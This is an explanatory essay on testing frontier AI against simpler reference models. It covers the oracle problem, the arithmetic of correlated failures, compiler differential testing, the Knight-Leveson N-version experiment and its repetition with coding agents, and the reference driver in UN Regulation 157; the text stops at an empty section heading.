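# Using simpler reference models as behavioural oracles for frontier AI

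## Test oracles, reference models and what a disagreement can show

A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to decide whether a system's output is acceptable. For a program that adds up invoices, the oracle can be a list of correct totals. For a frontier AI system (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, usually a large language model), no such list exists for much of the behaviour that worries safety testers. So testers often compare the system under test, the *target*, with a simpler or better-known *reference model*, such as an older version, a weaker model, a rulebook turned into a small program, or a group of rival models. If the two behave differently on the same input, the target may have done something unsafe, the reference may have made a mistake, or both answers may be fine.

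For more than forty years, software engineers have tested systems by comparing their outputs, and they learned early that this method misses errors when both systems make the same mistake. How many errors it misses depends on how often each system fails and how often they fail together.

### The oracle problem

Testing software involves choosing inputs and judging the outputs. Researchers have put far more work into automating the choice of inputs. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes judging the outputs as a bottleneck for automated testing as a whole, since generating a million inputs automatically is of little use if a person must then check a million outputs. The paper traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by the computer scientist William Howden.

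Three years later Howden wrote that testing needs some outside means of checking whether a program's output is correct. It could take many forms, including a table, a hand calculation, a simulation or an informal description of what the program should do. Michael Bolton, who writes about software testing at DevelopSense, quotes the passage and disputes it. He argues that an output is correct only relative to some model or principle, and that the oracle may itself be out of date, buggy or at odds with another oracle. A disagreement with a fallible oracle can therefore give reason to think that something is wrong, but no number of passed tests proves that a program is right.

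The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker considered programs that people write because they do not know the answer, and called these programs "non-testable". She and a colleague named Davis proposed having a different team write a second program for the same job, perhaps in a different programming language, and running both on the same inputs. This second program is a *pseudo-oracle*. If the two programs disagree, either one could have the bug. Weyuker also pointed out that a tester can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, a cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so a program that returns 4.2 for the cosine of 72 is wrong.

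Language models are non-testable in roughly this sense, for somewhat different reasons. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) lists four: the outputs are open-ended, one input has many valid responses, the right response depends heavily on context, and the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. If a parent asks what to do about a toddler's fever, for example, dozens of replies would be good. The set of good replies changes if the parent mentioned a seizure two messages earlier, and the model will word its reply differently if the parent asks again. A mismatch with a single reference answer would therefore be little evidence that the model's reply was bad.

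Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a *partial function* from test runs to true or false, meaning that it may return no verdict on some runs. They define the *ground truth* as an imaginary oracle that covers every run and is always right. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts really is acceptable, and *complete* if it accepts everything that really is acceptable. An unsound oracle therefore lets failures through, while an incomplete one raises false alarms. Barr and colleagues note that no oracle can in general be both sound and complete. A reference model used as an oracle is usually neither. In practice, "ground truth" has to mean verdicts that testers trust independently of the models they are comparing, usually from people or from a checkable answer.

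### Differential and metamorphic testing

Suppose someone types 17 × 23 into two pocket calculators, and one shows 391 while the other shows 381. At least one of them is broken, and the person can tell this without knowing the right answer. In *differential testing*, a tester gives two or more systems the same input and treats a difference in output as a possible fault. This method would not detect the fault if both calculators showed 381.

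For 2 + 3 × 4, a scientific calculator gives 14 because it multiplies first, while a four-function calculator may give 20 because it works from left to right. Both are working correctly, and their disagreement shows only that they follow different conventions.

Both complications appear in the classic account of the method. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes work at the computer maker Digital on compilers, the programs that translate human-written code into machine instructions. McKeeman calls evaluating the result the "ugliest problem in testing" and proposes using computer time instead of human effort. A generator writes random C programs, several compilers process each one, and engineers look only at the cases where the results differ. This exposed bugs that few people would think to look for. One compiler failed on a number with too many leading zeros, and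 another crashed on the constant 1E1000.

The C Standard deliberately leaves some constructs open, so two compilers can produce different results and both be correct. Whenever two compilers disagreed, McKeeman's team regenerated the same test program with a safety check around each arithmetic operation, reran it, and discarded the case if a check showed that the program had strayed outside the standard. They also found that random characters rarely got past the first stage of a compiler. To reach the deeper stages, the generator had to produce well-formed programs that did something.

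The second system can come from the same maker as the first. Gulzar, Zhu and Han report in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* that engineers at Google run two versions of the same software on the same input, with the older version as the reference. McKeeman also warns that checking that an output has not changed is worthless unless someone knows the old output was right.

*Metamorphic testing* needs no second system. The tester runs one program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs satisfy a relation that must hold between them, without knowing the correct output for any of them. The standard example is the sine function, for which sin(π − x) = sin x. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can still run the program on 1.2 and on π − 1.2 and compare the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program is wrong.

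*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general procedure for metamorphic testing: pick or generate some source inputs, derive related inputs from them, run the system on the whole group, and treat any violation of the expected relation between outputs as a failure that may need a closer look. The relation does not have to be numerical. For example, a hotel search narrowed by price should return a subset of the original results. When a system's output varies from run to run, exact equality is usually too strict, so testers use statistical versions of the relation.

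Metamorphic testing has a similar blind spot, because it checks only whether a program's answers are consistent with each other. A program that returned 0.5 for every input would pass the sine test. When testers apply the method to a language model, as in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), the model in effect serves as its own reference, and the test misses any error that the model makes on both versions of a question.

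### Kinds of reference

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which language models help to test ordinary software. They sort oracles by the source of their authority, meaning what one would point to in defending a verdict, and this approach also suits tests of the models themselves. The sources include a written specification, a separate implementation, an earlier version of the software, a person's criteria and a model's own trained-in knowledge. Two checks can look identical on the page but draw their authority from quite different sources. The ranking of these sources is conceptual, as they stress, and a bad specification can be worth less than a well-tested program.

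The references that testers have tried, or could try, on frontier AI fall into a handful of types:

- An independent build, which a separate team makes for the same job. This is Weyuker's pseudo-oracle.
- A readable standard: a short set of rules, or a small program, that states what acceptable behaviour is. Vehicle regulators use one in the form of an idealised careful driver.
- A surrogate, meaning a simple model that imitates or summarises more complex ones. Researchers can train a decision tree to copy a neural network (the usual word is *distil*), or fit a statistical model to the scores of many language models and look for one that does not fit.
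- An older version of the target.
- Peers, that is, other models of about the same capability.
- The target itself, on a reworded prompt.
- A weaker model that grades the target's answers. It does not have to do the task, only to judge whether someone else did it acceptably.

When the reference is a separate implementation, Mughal and Bilal tie the strength of the verdict to the reference's independence. An independently developed reference ranks highest, followed by existing implementations that testers compare with one another, and then by several programs written by the same language model. A language model's peers and predecessors are less independent than they may appear, because rival companies train on much of the same public text and successive versions from one company usually share data and methods.

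Two properties determine how useful any of these references is. The first is *fidelity*, how closely the reference reproduces what it stands for. A surrogate distilled from the target stands for the target's actual behaviour, while a reference built from a standard stands for the required behaviour. A perfect surrogate would never disagree with the target, and would be useful only because a person could read it and spot a bad rule in it. A perfect rendering of the standard would disagree with the target exactly when the target broke the standard. Older versions and peer models were not built to represent either kind of behaviour, so a tester who uses one is assuming that its behaviour was mostly acceptable, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

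The second property is *coverage*, the share of relevant inputs on which the reference gives a usable verdict. An oracle is defined as a partial function because its coverage can be incomplete. For example, a rulebook about medical advice gives no verdict on a request to write malware. If a reference covers 40% of relevant prompts and exposes 95% of the target's failures on those, it exposes 38% of all failures, provided that failures are spread evenly across the relevant prompts. Failures may well be more common outside the reference's coverage, because a new model is most likely to behave strangely in situations that nobody thought to write a rule for.

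### The arithmetic of a disagreement

In the simplest kind of safety property, the model either complies with or refuses each prompt, and exactly one of the two is acceptable. The target is wrong on a share p of prompts, and the reference on a share q. Because only two behaviours are possible, the two systems agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong. Agreement when both are wrong is *false agreement*, and FA is the share of prompts on which it happens.

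If the failures were independent, FA would simply be p times q. To allow for failures that go together, let A equal 1 when the target fails and 0 when it does not, and let B do the same for the reference. The average of A is p, and its standard deviation is √(p(1−p)); the same goes for B with q. The product AB equals 1 only when both systems fail, so the average of AB is FA. The covariance of A and B is then FA − pq, and their correlation ρ is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives:

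FA = pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to separate two reasons for a shared mistake. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from whatever the two systems have in common.

The other quantities follow by subtraction. The target fails alone on a share p − FA of prompts, and the reference fails alone on q − FA. Each of these produces a *flag*, a disagreement that the tester reports as a possible fault of the target. So:

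- the disagreement rate is p + q − 2FA
- *flag precision*, the share of flags that are real failures of the target, is (p − FA)/(p + q − 2FA)
- the *detection rate*, the share of the target's failures that a disagreement exposes, is 1 − FA/p

Suppose a tester runs 100,000 prompts. The target fails on 1,000 of them (1%) and the simpler reference fails on 5,000 (5%). If the failures are independent, both models fail on only 50 of the same prompts. The target then fails alone on 950 prompts and the reference fails alone on 4,950, which produces 5,900 flags. The tester has to review all of these flags, and only 16% are target failures, but they include 95% of the target's failures.

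A correlation of 0.3 makes the results much worse, because the two systems now fail together on about 700 prompts. The tester sees about 4,600 flags, of which about 300 (6.5%) are real, and 70% of the target's failures are never flagged. A tester who sees only the flags could mistake this for an improvement, because there are fewer of them.

The table gives these two cases and some others, all for 100,000 prompts and a target that fails on 1% of them.

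| Reference's failure rate (q) | Correlation (ρ) | Shared failures | Flags | Real failures flagged | Flag precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 50 | 5,900 | 950 | 16% | 95% |
| 5% | 0.15 | 375 | 5,249 | 625 | 12% | 62% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 701 | 4,599 | 299 | 6.5% | 30% |
| 5% | 0.44 (the maximum) | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 307 | 1,386 | 693 | 50% | 69% |
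| 0.1% | 0.3 | 95 | 909 | 905 | 99.5% | 90% |

The correlation between the two systems' failures has a maximum because they cannot share more failures than the more reliable system has. If the target fails on 1% of inputs and the reference on 5%, the maximum is about 0.44. At that maximum, the reference fails everywhere the target does, so every flag is a false alarm.

The guess of 0.3 is at least realistic, since Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.42 between language models judging the same claims. It may be a bit pessimistic for this example, because their models erred far more than 1% of the time, and rare failures at unequal rates leave less room for correlation. But even in the row for 0.15, more than a third of the target's failures are missing.

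Even a reference whose failures are correlated with the target's is better than none. A tester who read 4,600 prompts at random would find about 46 failures, compared with 300 from reading the 4,600 flagged prompts. But the target still fails on 0.73% of the roughly 95,400 prompts where the two systems agree, only slightly below its overall rate of 1%. If the failures were independent, that figure would be 0.05%. A correlated reference is therefore reasonably useful for finding some failures, but it gives testers little reason to conclude that the rest of the target's behaviour is safe.

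The last two rows of the table suggest that a more reliable reference would help most. Shared failures cannot exceed the reference's own failures, so when q is smaller than p, the detection rate is at least 1 − q/p, whatever the correlation. For example, a reference that fails a tenth as often as the target must expose at least 90% of the target's failures. A simpler system can be that reliable if the property is narrow enough. A short program that checks whether a reply contains a working credit card number may be far more reliable at that task than any frontier model. It is hard to see what simple system would be far more reliable than a frontier model at making broad judgements about harm.

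The blind spot also delays detection. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), a report to NASA with an appendix written jointly with Susan Brilliant, analyses what it calls comparison testing. It followed an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which found that separately written programs fail together more often than expected by chance. Brilliant and Knight define an overlap ratio r as the share of a fault's failures on which the program it is compared with produces the identical wrong output, so the detection rate is 1 − r. A fault that causes failure with probability p takes on average 1/p random tests to detect with a perfect oracle, and up to 1/((1 − r)p) with comparison testing. In the example with ρ = 0.3, r is 0.7, and the average wait for the first visible failure rises from 100 prompts to about 334.

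Their worst case is the relevant one for AI testing because nobody repairs an old language model during a test run. In ordinary software development, programmers also repair the faults they find in the second program. Repairing a fault exposes failures it had masked, so the wait is usually shorter.

All of this assumes that p, q and ρ are known, but measuring them requires ground truth, which the tester lacks. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution based on metamorphic testing. They show two models a claim and its opposite separately, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and then that it is more. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, because the claims can't both be true. Counting such cases gives a guaranteed minimum for false agreement. In their illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs out of 100 and contradict themselves in 6 of those,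 so the tester can certify a false agreement rate of at least 6% when the true rate is 10%. In the other four pairs, both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no amount of unlabelled data lets the tester distinguish such a case from one where both models are right, unless the tester adds assumptions about which claims are true. The minimum is therefore least informative for models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the models people would most like to rely on.

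The example also assumed that each prompt has one acceptable behaviour. Safety is harder to test than correctness because a delicate request usually has many acceptable answers, so two models can differ without either having failed. People also disagree about what counts as safe, so a reviewer who reads both answers may still be unable to say which, if either, was unsafe.

Suppose that on a further 10% of prompts the two models give different answers that are both acceptable. This adds 10,000 flags but no failures, so precision drops from 16% to 6% in the independent case, and from 6.5% to 2% with a correlation of 0.3. Richer answers do have one small advantage. When both models fail, their answers can visibly differ and raise a flag, whereas two wrong yes-or-no answers would match and raise none.

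McKeeman could discard harmless differences automatically because the C Standard specifies which constructs it leaves open. Safety testers mostly have to sort the differences themselves or have another model do it. Using another model brings back the original problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will respond to an action, warns that a learned judge is another model whose errors must be measured.

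## Independently written programs as each other's check, 1986 and 2026

Differential testing has its best record on compilers. McKeeman described in 1998 how a team at Digital found new compiler bugs every day. Most were in the compilers the team was using for comparison, so someone had to work out each time which compiler was at fault. To make the test programs readable, a script repeatedly deleted pieces of them, keeping each deletion only if the problem persisted. This typically shrank programs from 500 to 600 lines to just a few, often after 10,000 or more compilations.

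### Csmith and the C standard

Thirteen years later, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) applied the method on a much larger scale in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs. A script compiles each program with several compilers, runs the resulting executables, and compares the checksums of global variables that they print. With three or more compilers, one whose result differs from the others is suspected of having a bug.

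Csmith builds each program from the top down, starting with a single function. At each point it picks a construct that C's grammar allows, using a table of probabilities the researchers tuned by hand. It then picks a variable or function for the construct to use, or creates a new one. Finally, it discards the new fragment if adding it could make the program's meaning uncertain.

Most of Csmith's complexity comes from these checks. The C standard describes 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, where a compiler may do anything, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where it may choose among several options. For example, adding 1 to the largest number an integer variable can hold is undefined. Some compilers assume that this never happens and simplify the test "x + 1 > x" to true, even though they compute the largest integer plus 1 as a large negative number. The same program could therefore print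 different answers when compiled by two compilers, even if neither has a bug. McKeeman's team checked for such cases after finding a disagreement, while Csmith avoids generating them. The standard lets compiler writers decide another 114 matters, such as the size of an integer. Yang and colleagues thought it impossible to write realistic programs that avoid all of these, so they compared only compilers that handle them alike.

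Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two best-known open-source compilers. GCC's developers judged 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to block a release. In one case, the version of GCC in Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true. Yang and colleagues estimate that each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries. In a week of testing on identical machines, Csmith triggered 86 distinct compiler crashes and McKeeman's generator triggered 9.

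Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They admit that they would have missed an error shared by every compiler, but if shared errors were frequent, some would have shown up as two compilers agreeing on a wrong output while a third differed. They guess that most compiler bugs are in the stages that work on a compiler's own internal version of the program, and these versions differ a lot between compilers. They note that their experience contrasts with a well-known experiment from the 1980s.

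### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

That experiment tested the assumption behind *N-version programming*, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis had proposed in the 1970s. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and do so independently, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million. By the mid-1980s engineers were already using pairs of programs in critical systems. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red if their outputs differed.

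Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, also discuss using a second program as a pseudo-oracle. Two earlier experiments had accepted the output wherever two versions agreed, so they could not have detected an error that both versions shared.

In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a program from the same specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program, part of an imaginary anti-missile system, had to check radar echoes against 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 true-or-false values. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set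 of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from every program.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 output values differed from those of a 28th "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. So the experiment also relied on a reference program. They would have missed a fault common to all 28, though they point out that such a fault would only have strengthened their conclusion.

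Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

These failures show how much a tester's success can depend on the choice of reference. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on the same 323. A tester who compared the two would have caught program 8's failures only where the two programs were wrong in different ways. Program 24, also from Irvine, failed 260 times, but never on an input where a Virginia program failed, so comparing it with any of the nine Virginia programs would have exposed all its failures.

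About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program. For one condition, the program had to tell whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Knight and Leveson blamed the difficulty of the geometry and saw no ambiguity in the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to clean up. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different logical errors also led to correlated failures, because some inputs are difficult for several parts of the solution.

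### The defenders of N-version programming

Avizienis and three of his former students at UCLA, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, repeatedly criticized the experiment over the next few years. Knight and Leveson quote their objections and answer them one at a time in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis called the programming process "casual" and thought a stricter one would have removed most of the faults. Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests too few. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in one of Kelly's own experiments, although they conceded that Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs. The critics also cited a newer UCLA study that removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance and found only one identical pair. But that study did not test independence, because it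 counted identical faults and never checked whether the programs failed on the same inputs.

Avizienis and Lyu also considered the problem too small. Its specification was 6 pages long, compared with 64 for UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, the UCLA document was longer because it told programmers which algorithms to use, which left less room for the programs to differ.

Joseph's complaint about the definition of failure matters more for testing. Knight and Leveson counted two programs as failing together even if they gave different wrong answers. Joseph argued that a voting system produces a wrong result only if the wrong answers match. Joseph's distinction is the right one for testing, since a tester can still see that two different wrong answers disagree. Knight and Leveson replied that producing no answer is also a failure, which is true of a flight computer but not of a test. They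 added that voting on each of the 241 values separately gave the same results as before.

Knight and Leveson's account is partisan, but their critics had no experiment showing that the programs failed independently, and a later study found evidence against it. A NASA-led group that included Kelly collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson claimed only that calculations assuming independence may overestimate the reliability of N-version programming. They never said the technique was useless.

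### The repetition with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of the students. A coding agent is a language model inside software that lets it write files and run programs. They used five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models between them, and asked for each program in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69 combinations. Every agent received the original specification word for word, along with 15 worked examples.

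Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed all 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21, 12 never delivered the required program, 5 crashed immediately and 4 gave a wrong answer. Ron and colleagues ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of their own reference program. On 429 of those inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

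| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program, in a million tests | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | about 126 | 115 |

The programs failed together 3.7 times as often as independence would predict, compared with ten times in 1986, and almost all of this excess comes from one mistake. Conditions 9 and 14 ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the agents' programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie nearly on a line. A circle of radius 5 contains all three, but the circle that passes through them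 has a radius of 13. If the limit is 8, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

The mistake was widespread. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs and two others sharing a separate 10. In 1986, no input caused more than 8 of the 27 programs to fail. Changing the language or the agent did not help much. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 programs that ever failed, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those pairs combined programs from different agents. Safety standards often require the verifier to be organisationally separate from the builder, but *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) warns that an AI builder and its verifier may still share failure modes.

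Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. "Hard" fits the evidence better, because the wording about circles is clear and the programs got the geometry wrong. Ron and colleagues did find an ambiguity in conditions 3 and 10, which concern angles. The specification's glossary lets programmers measure an angle in either direction. In exact arithmetic the choice makes no difference, but the programs had to compare numbers to six significant digits, and in borderline cases the two directions give different answers. A program that followed the glossary could therefore "fail" against the reference. This probably explains the separate 10 inputs, a small part of the 429.

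Ron and colleagues also had every possible group of three programs vote, 17,296 groups in all. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. More than half of the 387 comes from the single worst program, whose partners outvoted it on nearly all of its 10,469 failures. The median was zero both before and after voting, and the share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of trios. Voting removed the failures that were peculiar to one program, but any trio containing two of the 18 programs with the circle mistake still failed on all 419 inputs.

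These results all come from one small problem, with one program per combination. The specification has been public for decades, so the models may have seen it in training, perhaps along with solutions.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) covers far more problems. The researchers had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared the rest in pairs. If failures were independent, two programs that each fail 6 tests out of 30, for example, would share 1.2 failures on average. Among programs that failed at least one test, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than independence predicts. On edge cases, such as inputs of the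 maximum size, the figure was 72%.

Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that some of this overlap arises because some tests are harder than others. That would matter to someone looking for the cause, but the shared errors go unflagged either way.

Majority votes of five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain possible if the programs had been independent. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Prompts that asked for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. So a tester who wants an independent reference should use a different model, rather than just ask the same model for a different approach.

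Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but mostly from the same mistake of relying on a grid's overall dimensions and ignoring how its values were arranged. They call this an illusion of diversity. It is fairly good news for a tester, because programs that make the same mistake but fail on different inputs still disagree, so comparing them still reveals a problem.

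The twelve models were mostly small or old by 2026 standards, and the strongest overlapped least with the others. Stronger models might therefore share fewer failures, though the circle mistake also appeared in programs from much newer models. Contest problems also have precise statements and a single correct behaviour, so Nogueira and colleagues expect less independence in ordinary software.

### Why comparison can pay without independence

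Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, took a more favourable view of N-version programming, concluding that several diverse versions are significantly more reliable than a single version of the best current quality. According to Popov and Strigini, in *Reliability of Diverse Systems*, this argument drew on the reliability advantage in Knight and Leveson's data. The same experiment also gave evidence that versions do not fail independently. The two findings are compatible, because a group of programs can share far more failures than chance predicts and still fail less often than its average member. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, specify that diverse systems are more reliable "on average".

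The average version is a weak baseline if someone can identify the best one. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the best pair of models reached 97%, but the stronger model in that pair reached 98% alone. Twenty-seven of the agents' programs never failed, so no vote could improve on them. But identifying the best version requires trusted answers, and people compare versions when they don't have any.

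A tester also needs less from the group than a voting system does, because a test only has to produce a disagreement, not the right answer. Suppose the target is one of the 18 programs with the circle mistake, and the tester picks a reference at random from the other 47. There is a 36% chance that the reference has the same fault, in which case both programs are likely to give the same wrong answers and the comparison probably exposes none of the 419 failures. If the reference doesn't have the fault, the comparison exposes all of them. With five random references, the chance that all five share the fault is only 0.4%. However, extra references cause more false alarms, since each brings faults of its own.

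This works because most of the programs got the circle right. If a mistake is so natural that nearly everyone makes it, adding references helps little. That may be why compilers and interceptor programs behaved so differently. The interceptor's shared faults came from the task, since anyone writing such a program has to work out the geometry. Many of the compiler bugs came from optimisations, which make programs faster but aren't needed to translate C correctly, and each compiler performs them in its own way.

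Compiler testers also have the C standard. Yang and colleagues used it to restrict their tests to programs with exactly one correct result, so they could treat nearly every disagreement between compilers as a bug in at least one of them. Developers could also settle disputes with it by reading a few lines of C and working out what they should print. Testers have no document that serves either purpose for most open-ended behaviour of a language model. A company's written policy, for example, has no counterpart to the standard's list of 191 undefined behaviours.

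## The reference driver in the rules for automated vehicles

Regulators have written the standard for one narrow kind of driving as a small simulation that anyone can run. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on a motorway while a human driver stays ready to take over. It was the first international regulation for approving cars that drive themselves in this way, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. It took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, an amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes.

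No car can avoid every collision, because another driver may swerve in front of it and leave no room to stop. The regulation, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union in 2021, therefore forbids only collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To find out which are preventable, engineers simulate a "competent and careful human driver" in the same situation. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the automated car should avoid it too.

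This simulated driver is a reference built from a standard. It was not trained to imitate an automated car, as a distilled surrogate is trained to imitate a neural network, so there is no particular reason to expect it to share the car's mistakes. Its role also differs from that of a second compiler. The driving simulation already shows whether the automated car hit something, so the reference is needed only to judge whether the crash was excusable.

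### Two simulated drivers

The current text from UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, applies this idea to three situations. Another car cuts in from the next lane, the car ahead pulls out and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. An annex offers two simulated drivers as guidance. Performance model 1 waits for a fixed time and then brakes hard. Performance model 2, also known as the Fuzzy Safety Model, can start earlier and brakes in proportion to the danger. Neither can steer out of the way. For a cut-in, their main settings are:

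| | Fixed-delay model (Performance model 1) | Fuzzy model (Performance model 2) |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | The other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | The two cars' paths are likely to cross and the gap is too short |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to perceive the risk, then 0.75 s to react | 0.75 s |
| Braking force | 7.6 m/s² (0.774 g) | Up to 4 m/s² as a precaution, up to 6 m/s² in an emergency |
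| Further condition | A collision is less than 2 s away | None |

The 0.375 m allows for a car's ordinary wandering within its lane. The time to a collision is the gap between the cars divided by their closing speed.

The fuzzy model calculates two danger scores between 0 and 1. The first is above zero if comfortable braking might not be enough to prevent a collision if the other car brakes hard. The second is above zero if comfortable braking might not be enough even if the other car keeps its present speed. The first score alone produces gentle braking, and the second makes the braking harder.

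### One cut-in with numbers

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h and a car in the next lane at 64 km/h, so the gap closes at 10 m/s. The slower car drifts across at a steady 1 m/s. When its centre passes the 0.375 m limit, the gap is 20 m.

The fixed-delay model starts braking 1.15 seconds later, when the gap is down to 8.5 m. Its brakes take 0.6 seconds to reach full force, and in that time the gap shrinks by another 5.5 m and the closing speed falls to 7.7 m/s. Eliminating the remaining closing speed takes another 7.7² / (2 × 7.6) = 3.9 m. The simulated driver needs 9.4 m and has 8.5 m, so it hits the other car at a closing speed of about 14 km/h, and the collision counts as unpreventable under this model.

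The fuzzy model reacts to the sideways movement itself, which began 0.375 seconds before the other car reached the limit. It starts braking when the gap is about 16 m. Even if it never brakes harder than 4 m/s², it needs only 14 m, so by this model the same collision is preventable.

The body of the regulation also contains a mandatory rule for cut-ins. The automated car must avoid the collision if, when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking, the time to collision is more than

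closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s² and the second for a machine's quicker reactions. In this example the threshold is 1.18 seconds. If the marking is 0.8 m from the other car's side at the start, the gap is 12.75 m when the wheel reaches that point, and the time to collision is 1.28 seconds. This is above the threshold, so the automated car has to avoid a crash that one of the two model drivers could not. According to the annex, an automated system may be able to prevent some collisions that are "unpreventable" by human standards.

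### The Joint Research Centre's comparison

The fuzzy model came from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) compared it with the fixed-delay model, the mandatory formula, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of safe-distance rules developed by the Intel company Mobileye. They simulated cut-ins at every combination of a range of gaps, sideways speeds, and car speeds up to 130 km/h, and recorded the cut-ins in which each model crashed.

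The formula and the fixed-delay model gave similar results, since both respond only to emergencies. RSS and the fuzzy model also avoided crashes in which the other car started far ahead and drifted over slowly, because they began braking early. Mattas and colleagues found real drivers doing the same in drone footage of German motorways, slowing down gently a few seconds before the other car reached the lane marking.

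RSS and the fuzzy model had different outcomes in two kinds of cut-in. RSS always brakes fully, so it avoided some crashes at slightly shorter gaps. But it also crashed in some situations where the other three models did not. In these, a much slower car was just ahead in the next lane and drifting over very gradually. A driver who kept going would have passed it before their paths crossed, but RSS braked as a precaution and the cars collided. The fuzzy model checks for this by comparing the time the other car needs to drift across with the time needed to get past it.

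Mattas and colleagues concluded that the fuzzy model, which they had designed themselves, was the most suitable of the four, and regulators added it to the regulation. The German footage can reveal when a model brakes needlessly or wrongly treats a crash as unavoidable in a situation that a human handled. But because the footage contains no crashes, it can't show whether a model avoids crashes that a careful human would not, which would make the standard too strict.

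Even a reference this simple can give different results depending on who programs it. The regulation's text gives the driver 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk. Mattas and colleagues instead had the driver perceive it after the other car had drifted a further 0.72 m, which takes 0.4 seconds at a sideways speed of 1.8 m/s but 0.72 seconds at 1 m/s. In the worked example, the longer delay would raise the minimum gap for a preventable collision from about 21 m to about 24 m, so a cut-in at 22 m would no longer count as preventable.

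### Tests on real near-crashes

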